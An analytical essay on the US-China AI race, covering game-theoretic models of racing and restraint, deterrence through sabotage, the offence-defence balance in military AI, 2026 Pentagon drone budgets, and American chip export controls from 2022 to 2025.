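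The size of the prize matters just as much. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, a disaster would have to be 57 per cent likely before holding back became the best response to a rival that held back. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials who think losing the race is intolerable might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

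The game also assumes that holding back is safe. Sarah Kreps questions this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, mutual restraint is worth less than 3, and justifying it requires a higher *c*.

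### What the formal models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow it down. More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, better information can also make a disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping a few precautions could put it in front.

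This is awkward for institutionalists, who expect information to calm a rivalry. But *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reports that research by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggests that changing what competitors know can promote cooperation. The kind of information probably matters. Proof that a rival is keeping a promise gives a government a reason to keep its own, while news that the rival is a month from winning may give the government a reason to break that promise.

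Abraham and colleagues, all at RAND, built a model of two identical countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets *B*. Each can develop AGI carefully or accelerate, and *x* is the chance, below one half, that a careful country beats an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss, written here as *L*. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when

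(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *L*.

The first bracket is how much a country improves its odds of winning by accelerating against a careful rival, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 1.8. Both countries accelerate if the shared loss is less than 1.8. If it is more, mutual caution is also stable, although either country would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

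The model assumes that both governments see the same risks. If Washington instead puts the loss at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1, Beijing will accelerate no matter what Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, will accelerate too. A race therefore starts if either government is unworried.

In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, so governments that think it is close will find restraint harder. Suppose the left side of the formula exceeds the loss by 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, mutual caution is stable as long as it gives each country at least 0.11 more per round before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to give each country at least 1 more.

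*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a more hopeful conclusion by starting from the main premise of the case for racing. Supporters of an American crash programme say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman answer that, if so, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They add that losing control of such a system would be fatal, and that the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy. They conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, which makes the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

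If Katzke and Futerman's table of payoffs is read to match their text, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice even if the rival is only 11 per cent likely to hold back. The numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is low because mutual restraint is valued so far above the other outcomes. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government that cares about survival would race. The United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It therefore builds one, unless an agreement can make China less likely to do so.

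In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk. That is a reason to doubt that two great powers would stay stuck in a stag hunt. If Washington and Beijing both saw the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do, a few serious meetings should do a lot to help them hold back. If they kept racing afterward, that would suggest that at least one of them valued winning more than Katzke and Futerman assume, or was not convinced that the other feared disaster.

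The models so far treat the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one be ahead. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Both race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, but if they fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, depending on the conditions, either each will pause only if it trusts the other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

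Many Americans fear that the United States, which leads by roughly half a year, would pause while China kept racing. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They concede that the room for a pause looks limited now, but think it is growing because people are becoming more afraid. They cite open letters by researchers and opinion polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until it was demonstrably safe. Such letters and polls are weak evidence of governments' payoffs, which are the ones that count in the model, and almost no evidence of Beijing's.

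*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses no formal model. Besides war and loss of control, it stresses that a country could start a race and lose it. This risk lowers the value of racing for any government that isn't confident of winning, whether in Washington or Beijing.

### Fast shifts in power and the commitment problem

Fearon asked in 1995 why rational governments ever fight. War is costly, so there should always be a deal that both sides would prefer. He found two convincing explanations for why they fail to reach it. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. AI makes the first problem worse because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Two countries could therefore each go to war expecting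 to win.

The second problem, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, can arise even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year, so having all of it forever is worth 10. China has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but an American breakthrough in AI will cut that chance to 10 per cent next year. Fighting a war reduces each country's payoff by 1.

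If China attacks now, it gets 5 on average minus the cost of 1, or 4. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year, and after that the United States can take everything, because a war would then be worth nothing to China (10 per cent of 10, minus 1). Attacking is therefore rational, even though an even split forever would give each country 5, more than either gets from war. China can't rely on that offer because the United States would gain by abandoning it once it was stronger.

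In this example China fears the peace it would have to accept, not an American attack. The costly signals that Glaser recommends would not solve the problem, because they only show what a state wants today, and China already judges American motives correctly. Slowing the shift in power or sharing its benefits would help. Fearon mentions the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. In AI, a leader might give its rival access to its best models, though it would be very reluctant to do so if it worried about relative gains.

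Germany's leaders had a similar fear in 1914. They thought Russia was growing dangerously strong, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any country has superintelligence. In the example above, however, China would do better to wait if its losses from war exceeded 4, and losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than the value of anything the two countries are likely to be dividing.

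In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon does not think AGI will shift power enough to justify a preventive attack or an all-out race. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a completely successful first strike or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against an enemy using decoys. A defence would have to stop missiles that can change course unpredictably, and a desperate country could smuggle bombs across a border as others smuggle drugs.

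Fearon expects even a huge economic lead to bring little power over a nuclear-armed rival's vital interests. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a strong ally to deter an invasion. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological weapons, which he thinks could give Washington and Beijing a common interest in controls.

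Fearon's argument is the best reason to think that the prize is smaller than the racers believe, but it has limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a complete monopoly on power from "subnuclear dominance", in which a country subdues others without touching their nuclear deterrent, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. Fearon's argument is strong against the monopoly but weaker against subnuclear dominance. He accepts that better targeting could help China seize Taiwan. He also accepts that countries may build more weapons to keep their deterrents safe, which could itself be dangerous. Leaders who wrongly thought that a rival was about to escape retaliation might still attack.

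### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping the peace through the threat of preventive sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country would try to gain dominance through superintelligence, because it would know that its rivals would wreck the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

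In the original game, without any disaster, the threat of sabotage works by reducing the value of racing alone. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and let a sabotaged racer get a payoff of 1. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 4*q*, which falls below 3 once *q* passes one half. If the prize is 20, sabotage has to succeed about 89 per cent of the time. The threat is therefore least likely to work when the prize is largest and deterrence is most needed.

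According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Both conditions are fragile, because a country that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide and protect its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is fairly sympathetic to the arrangement and suggests it is a form of defensive realism. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, countries could threaten only missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

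Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that threats of retaliation may deter a missile attack on American data centres, since nobody could launch one anonymously. Threats are much less likely to deter subtle sabotage that the attacker expects to deny, although attacks small enough to hide may also do little damage. Mueller recommends considering stronger protection, threats and reassurance together. Following his advice on protection would reduce the vulnerability on which mutual sabotage depends.

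He also points out that China may not want to stop an American project. It could let the Americans pay for the breakthrough, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better.

States may also sabotage each other routinely instead of using sabotage as a deterrent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The incentives get worse when Root adds decisive "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated play, although institutionalists usually expect repeated play to help. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

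Other RAND researchers would rather not rely on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's AI weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. This kind of resilience needs no agreement with Beijing, and it weakens the reason for racing by making second place less frightening.

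### Whether the inventor gets the prize

In all of these arguments, the country that arrives first gets some special reward. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that history supports this. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power by using machine tools in one industry after another. A century later Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, yet the United States put computers to wider use and stayed ahead.

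Ding attributes the difference largely to skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a factory or an office, and a few brilliant laboratories can't replace them. For AI, this means a six-month lead in developing the best model matters much less than how many hospitals, factories and government offices use a good one. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on earlier work by Ding and Allan Dafoe to argue that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, a country can stay competitive without being at the technological frontier.

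The race can change greatly if the country that comes second can adopt the winner's technology. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, raising that country's payoff from 4 to 9 for this reason lowers the left side of their formula from 1.8 to 0.3, so even a small shared danger makes mutual caution stable. They acknowledge that a second-mover advantage could change the game altogether. They also note evidence that China may care more about adopting advanced models widely than about building them first, which agrees with Kyle Chan's testimony about Chinese aims.

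Ding's evidence comes from a few cases that unfolded over decades. AI could break the pattern if it sped up its own development. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. By the paper's calculation, even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A rival might not have time to catch up by adopting the technology.

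Fearon's chapter gives Ding some support here. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be funded and manufactured, and troops have to be trained to use it, with people disagreeing at every stage. If factories are the bottleneck, China, with its lead in industrial robots, could get more out of a given model than the country that invented it. Ding's account seems the better guide to economic power for the next few years, but it is less reliable for hacking, because a government can use a new model against foreign networks without first rebuilding its economy.

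Competition would continue even if Ding were entirely right. Governments could still worry about relative gains from adoption, and each would still want chips and electricity. But they would have much less reason to skip safety tests to finish a few months earlier.

### What each theory has to believe about the payoffs

Offensive realists can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue for racing. A government that assumes the worst about its rival sees almost no chance that the rival will hold back, and in the first version of the catastrophe game it should then race even if disaster is 50 per cent likely. But it has to believe that its own project adds little to the danger its rival has already created. If each project adds substantial risk, a government that wants to survive may be safer holding back even while its rival races. The case for racing also depends on a lead in AI lasting long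 enough to become military or economic power, which Ding's history gives offensive realists reason to doubt.

Defensive realists have to show that mutual restraint is worth more than racing while the other side holds back, at least to a government that only wants security. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons implies that the prize is smaller, and the risk of catastrophe makes racing for it less attractive. These two reasons are in some tension, because an AI that could never defeat a nuclear arsenal may also be less likely to escape human control and destroy both countries. Someone who plays down AI's military power therefore has to explain why it is still so dangerous. One answer is that a model could help terrorists start a pandemic without being able to defeat an army.

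Institutionalists can accept that each government is tempted to race while the other holds back, as long as the prize is moderate and each has time to notice cheating and respond, as in the repeated game. But if both governments preferred mutual restraint to racing alone, and each knew the other did, a few conversations might be enough, and elaborate institutions would add little.

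## Whether military AI favours attack and whether an arms race is under way

Defensive realists expect competition to be fiercest where attack seems easy and outsiders cannot tell whether a capability is meant for attack or defence. Military AI could meet both conditions, one or neither, and a hacking model may differ from a drone in this respect.

### An advantage that can reverse

People have been bad at predicting which new weapons will favour attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argue that forecasters could do better by asking whether a technology creates a new kind of force or more of an existing one. The dreadnought battleship was a new kind of force, while the naval race that followed between Britain and Germany only added more dreadnoughts. Militaries learn to use a new kind of weapon by trial and error, so its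 effects are hard to foresee, whereas growth in numbers has more regular effects.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a land invasion. While both armies are small, the defender has to leave parts of the border poorly guarded, so enlarging both armies mainly helps the attacker, who can send more soldiers through the gaps. If the armies keep growing, the defender eventually closes the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and think it is likely in many areas where a defender has a lot of weak points to protect.

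Software is one of those areas. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *p* of them. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can use only those it found and the defender missed, which number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs 80% in time |
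|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the danger is greatest when each side finds half the flaws and disappears when both find all of them. Slow repairs remove much of the benefit to the defender. A power company that takes months to install updates could stay vulnerable even after AI has found every flaw in its software.

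This calculation assumes that both sides have equally good tools. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defender repairs 50 per cent, the attacker can use 45 per cent. If the shares are reversed, it can use only 5 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is therefore less comforting for a country whose models are well behind its rival's. But two countries with similar models may find mostly the same flaws, which would help the defender.

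### Hacking, drones and submarines

Maschmeyer (2025) argues in *Deception and Detection* that AI helps cyber defence more than attack. Hackers need to deceive creatively, which he says AI models do poorly, while defenders need to recognise patterns, which the models do very well. He expects countries that automate their defences to gain a growing advantage over those that concentrate on automating attacks.

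Tests of 2026 models cast doubt on the claim that AI is weak at attacking. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3 described earlier, the best American models completed most of a simulated network attack and fully exploited about half of the browser flaws. This suggests that an attacker can make considerable progress without much creative deception. It doesn't refute Maschmeyer, because the results don't show how much the same models would help a defender. For now, AI probably helps well-run organisations defend themselves and makes neglected networks easier to attack.

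Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, expects militaries to adopt AI fastest, and most dangerously, in cyberwarfare. According to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that is partly because logistics don't slow software down the way they slow armies. If he is right, fast adoption in cyberwarfare would be poor evidence for defensive realism. Governments might be moving quickly there because it is easy, whether or not they think attack has the advantage.

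Drones may follow the same pattern as software. A large swarm of cheap drones could overwhelm an aircraft carrier by attacking from more directions, or in more waves, than the ship's defences can handle. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that growing swarms could favour attackers at first, and defenders later if they have enough drones to cover their weak points. They imagine swarms that eventually contain billions of drones, so the shift towards defence could be a long way off.

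Automation also helps defenders react. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that militaries already need it to protect ships, bases and vehicles from rockets and missiles. He worries more about speed than about which side has the advantage. If each military automates more decisions to keep up with the other, fighting could become too fast for people to control. Automated trading has caused a similar problem in financial markets, where prices sometimes collapse within moments. Regulators can require automatic halts in trading, but no one can impose a halt on the United States and China. Automation could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it helps defenders on the battlefield.

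The most worrying case may be at sea. *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace, and navies might be able to find missile submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. That would weaken Fearon's argument that no country can count on destroying all of another's nuclear weapons. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, and none of the national security experts interviewed for the paper felt confident predicting the future.

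### Why civilian AI looks like military AI

AI chips are harder for outsiders to identify as military than missiles are, because the same chips can train a model for a hospital or for an army. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, draws on work by Alan Hickey of OpenAI to explain why. The data, algorithms and compute that go into a model have many uses, and more capable models move more easily from one task to another. Outsiders can learn more from who uses a model and where, but those facts are also the easiest to hide.

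Kot argues that technology cannot be the whole explanation, because Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips and this worries Washington far less than China's progress does. He therefore also considers how far a country's government can direct private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. Where government control is strong and the industries are closely linked, foreign governments find it hard to believe that a civilian purchase will stay civilian, and may treat it as military.

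The same reasoning applies to the United States. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are even more closely mixed in American defence innovation than in China's. Chinese planners have seen the American defence industry as both a threat and an example to follow since the late 1990s. American AI companies at first refused military work but now increasingly accept it, so Beijing also has good reason to wonder what a new American AI model is for.

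### Kot's history of American suspicion

Kot builds on defensive realism and tests his idea on American export policy toward China. Under Mao Zedong, the Chinese economy was heavily militarised, and American officials saw no useful difference between its civilian and military parts. The United States kept an almost total trade embargo until 1971.

The 1980s fit the theory less well. Washington wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it had little reason to distinguish civilian from military buyers. It even sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells. Kot accepts that the distinction became important only after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the Soviet collapse and new tension over Taiwan had made Washington worry about the Chinese military.

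During the 1990s China gave private companies more freedom and reorganised many defence firms as commercial ones. American officials came to believe that they could tell civilian customers from military ones, and based their export rules on this distinction. Under limits introduced in 1996, Chinese civilians could buy, without an export licence, computers more than three times as powerful as those military buyers could. This approach persisted, and in 2020 American companies exported $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, 97.9 per cent of it without a licence.

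Xi Jinping's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to put civilian technology and money at the service of defence, made the distinction between civilian and military technology harder to believe in. Kot traces the American reaction through the Entity List, a government blacklist of foreign organisations that American exporters may not freely supply. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries listed for supporting military use in China rose from 132 to 712. Such entries made up about two-thirds of all the additions he counted. In October 2022 Washington went further and restricted exports of advanced chips to all buyers in China.

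Kot shows convincingly that American officials relied on this distinction for decades and then lost faith in it. It is less clear that this loss of faith caused the tighter controls. China was also becoming much more powerful, and an offensive realist would expect Washington to restrict a stronger rival even if Chinese companies had disclosed all their customers. Another explanation for the looser controls of the 1990s is that other countries were willing to sell China the same goods, so American restrictions would have cost American companies business and done little for security.

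Kot uses the strictness of the controls as a sign of how threatened Washington felt, which makes it harder to show that fear caused the controls. The official reasons for blacklisting a company may also be incomplete. The US government blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 mainly for breaking sanctions on Iran, but Kot notes that Washington also hoped to put pressure on Beijing in trade talks. He warns that he studied a single case, and he looked only at American perceptions of China.

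A better test would compare companies with similar technology but different military ties. When Kot compiled his data in 2025, the model developer Zhipu was on the Entity List for aiding military modernisation, while DeepSeek and Baidu were not. His theory predicts this kind of variation. But the country-wide chip controls applied to all three, which suggests that Washington had stopped relying on such differences where they might have mattered most.

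### What would count as an arms race

Scharre borrows a definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which sets several conditions:

- **Abnormal growth:** two or more countries increase their military spending unusually fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25.
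- **Rivalry:** the countries have roughly comparable capabilities, and the foreign and defence policies of each depend heavily on the other's.
- **Reciprocity:** the growth comes from military competition between them rather than from separate domestic causes.

In 2021 Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the rivalry condition for an arms race, but he found that spending on military AI clearly fell short. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He concluded that the two countries were in a security dilemma, which is dangerous even without an arms race. In the later interview with Rodriguez, he put AI at about 1 per cent of the budget and said that the real competition was over which military could adopt the technology successfully.

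Private spending on AI is far larger, but most of it doesn't pay for weapons. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the leading AI companies seek profits and are not building weapons. Kot still defends "arms race" as a metaphor for the whole AI competition, since each government acts partly out of fear of falling behind. He agrees that neither government was spending abnormal sums on AI weapons when he wrote. But the metaphor makes any fast-growing industry look like a military threat.

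Scharre's definition is based on budgets, so it could miss a race in which both sides kept updating the models inside the same drones. AI is mostly software, and a military might improve its weapons greatly without spending much more.

### What Washington asked for and what it may get

The Pentagon's budget request of April 2026 would have changed Scharre's answer for the American side. It sought $1.5 trillion for the 2027 financial year, 42 per cent more than the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this included $75 billion for drones and technology to counter them. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that this was the largest such investment in American history.

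Most of the money, $54.6 billion, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests and develops drones and the software to run them. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million it had received the year before. Overall American spending on drones would have grown much less. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brought "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time. Some of the increase was therefore probably money that other parts of the military would have spent anyway.

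The plan also relied on unusual funding. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in a separate bill that Congress would have to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. By November that bill was in serious trouble. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion version was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

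The Senate's draft is much smaller. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides nearly $1.1 trillion in total and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. The total is about 4 per cent above the previous year's budget before adjusting for inflation, which is below Wallace's normal rate, though the comparison is rough because the Senate's bill leaves out military construction. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expects a final total closer to $1 trillion, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation*.

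Whether the United States passes Wallace's test therefore depends on what one measures. The request as a whole would pass easily, but the budget that Congress seems likely to approve would fail. DAWG would pass on either figure, since even $3 billion is 13 times what it had before, although some of that may again be regrouped money. DAWG is small enough to grow this fast without making the military as a whole grow abnormally.

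The new Autonomous Warfare Command shows a similar gap between ambition and funding. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to be operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must pass a law to create such a command, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if it doesn't. The command's start-up money was also to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

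### What outsiders can see of China's build-up

China's published defence budget is much less informative. The government announced an increase of 7.2 per cent for 2025, which is between Wallace's normal rate and his threshold for an arms race, but the budget has no separate figure for AI and leaves out some military spending. A Chinese programme as large as the one the Pentagon proposed could be hidden in the defence budget, in the budgets of other ministries or in subsidies to companies.

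Contracts give a partial view of what the Chinese military buys. Kot cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of 343 AI contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2020. The PLA was buying autonomous vehicles, target-recognition software, electronic warfare tools and systems that predict when equipment will need repairs. About 61 per cent of the known suppliers were private technology companies, most of them small, and two-thirds had started since 2010.

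These contracts show that the Chinese military wanted AI for many of the same purposes as the US military. They come from a single year, so they can't show how fast its spending was growing. They probably also omit the most sensitive work, which Kot thinks the military reserves for companies with security clearance. Older figures suggest that the civilian contribution was narrow, since fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016.

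### Whether each side is responding to the other

Some American programmes are clearly aimed at China. DAWG absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins". Kot describes a Chinese government plan to use AI for "leapfrog developments" in military capability that would let China surpass the United States.

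Other motives have little to do with the rivalry. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) presents the new command as part of a shift away from costly conventional weapons. The command's official mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Hurst justified the drone budget by saying drones were reshaping the battlefield. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars speed up military AI competition by serving as testing grounds. American and Chinese officers may therefore be learning from the same wars rather than from each other.

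The record to December 2026 shows rivalry and imitation, but it doesn't show that either government changed a particular programme because of one on the other side. A budget revised soon after a discovery about the rival would be better evidence. Congress may also provide a test if it refuses most of the drone money for domestic reasons, because American plans would then shrink without any change in Chinese behaviour. China should slow down over the next few years if it was responding to the United States, and carry on if it was modernising for its own reasons. However, Beijing might react to what the Pentagon requested rather than what Congress approved, since a cautious planner would not rely on Congress refusing again.

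### What this means for the three theories

The evidence shows a military competition in AI but does not establish an arms race. Both kinds of realist expected the competition. Offensive realists also expect each side to pursue every useful advantage it can afford, so they would predict the Pentagon's request for DAWG. Congress's reluctance is harder for them to explain, because the request was less than 4 per cent of the proposed defence budget and the United States could probably have afforded it. An offensive realist could reply that members of Congress doubted the money would buy useful weapons, or needed it for more urgent things. Rogers did say that any reconciliation bill would have to be much smaller and deal with the costs of Venezuela and Iran.

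Kot's history gives defensive realism some support, because American suspicion grew as China's civilian and military sectors became harder to tell apart. The theory also predicts that competition will be fiercest where attack has the advantage. This remains untested, because nobody has comparable figures for what the two countries spend on hacking, drones and submarine tracking, and experts disagree about which of these favour attack.

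Defensive realists also expect both governments to take easy precautions against accidents, and Hegseth's order on military AI is some evidence against this. According to Lawfare, the order said that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The order does not show which tests the military has skipped, and militaries sometimes skip tests for reasons other than competition with a rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.

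Institutionalists expect competition to slow when the two sides exchange information that each can check. Neither country lets the other inspect its military AI, so this prediction remains untested.

Chinese secrecy leaves all of these judgements open to revision. Wallace's definition requires fast growth in both countries, but outsiders can measure it properly only in the United States. If Beijing has secretly multiplied its spending on autonomous weapons, the competition is closer to an arms race than it appears from the public figures. American officials cannot rule that out, which gives them a reason to ask Congress for the drone money again.

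## Export controls from 2022 to 2026 and the motives behind them

Export controls are a better record of how the United States and China respond to each other than military budgets are. Both governments publish their controls, with dates, technical limits and official reasons, whereas China hides much of its military spending.

### The chip rules from 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Sellers needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips in China and required Americans to get permission before helping to make them there.

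Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the A800. It was as powerful as the restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly, so it stayed within the rules. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and began relying mainly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some weaker chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits.

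| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Allowed until April 2025, then licensed from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Effectively barred until January 2026, when licences became possible |

BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the 2023 changes were meant to keep China from obtaining critical technologies to modernise its armed forces. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) noted that the press already expected further updates at least once a year.

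Offensive realists would expect a leading state to deny its rival the best chips and to keep closing loopholes. The official reason for the controls sounds more like defensive realism, since it concerns a particular threat, but the controls applied to every buyer in China. The rules would look the same whether BIS thought it could no longer tell civilian buyers from military ones, as Kot argues, or wanted to hold back the whole Chinese AI industry.

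China began to respond with export controls of its own. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and that October it announced limits on graphite three days after the American rules. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory used in AI chips and more chipmaking tools. The next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its Commerce Ministry cited national security, much as BIS had. The speed of these responses suggests retaliation, which defensive realists expect from a country that feels threatened. Offensive realists would also expect China to retaliate wherever it could.

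BIS issued several more rules as Joe Biden left office. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories to run on their customers. The most ambitious rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also covered the weights of closed AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. About 18 close allies could buy chips freely, while most other countries faced caps.

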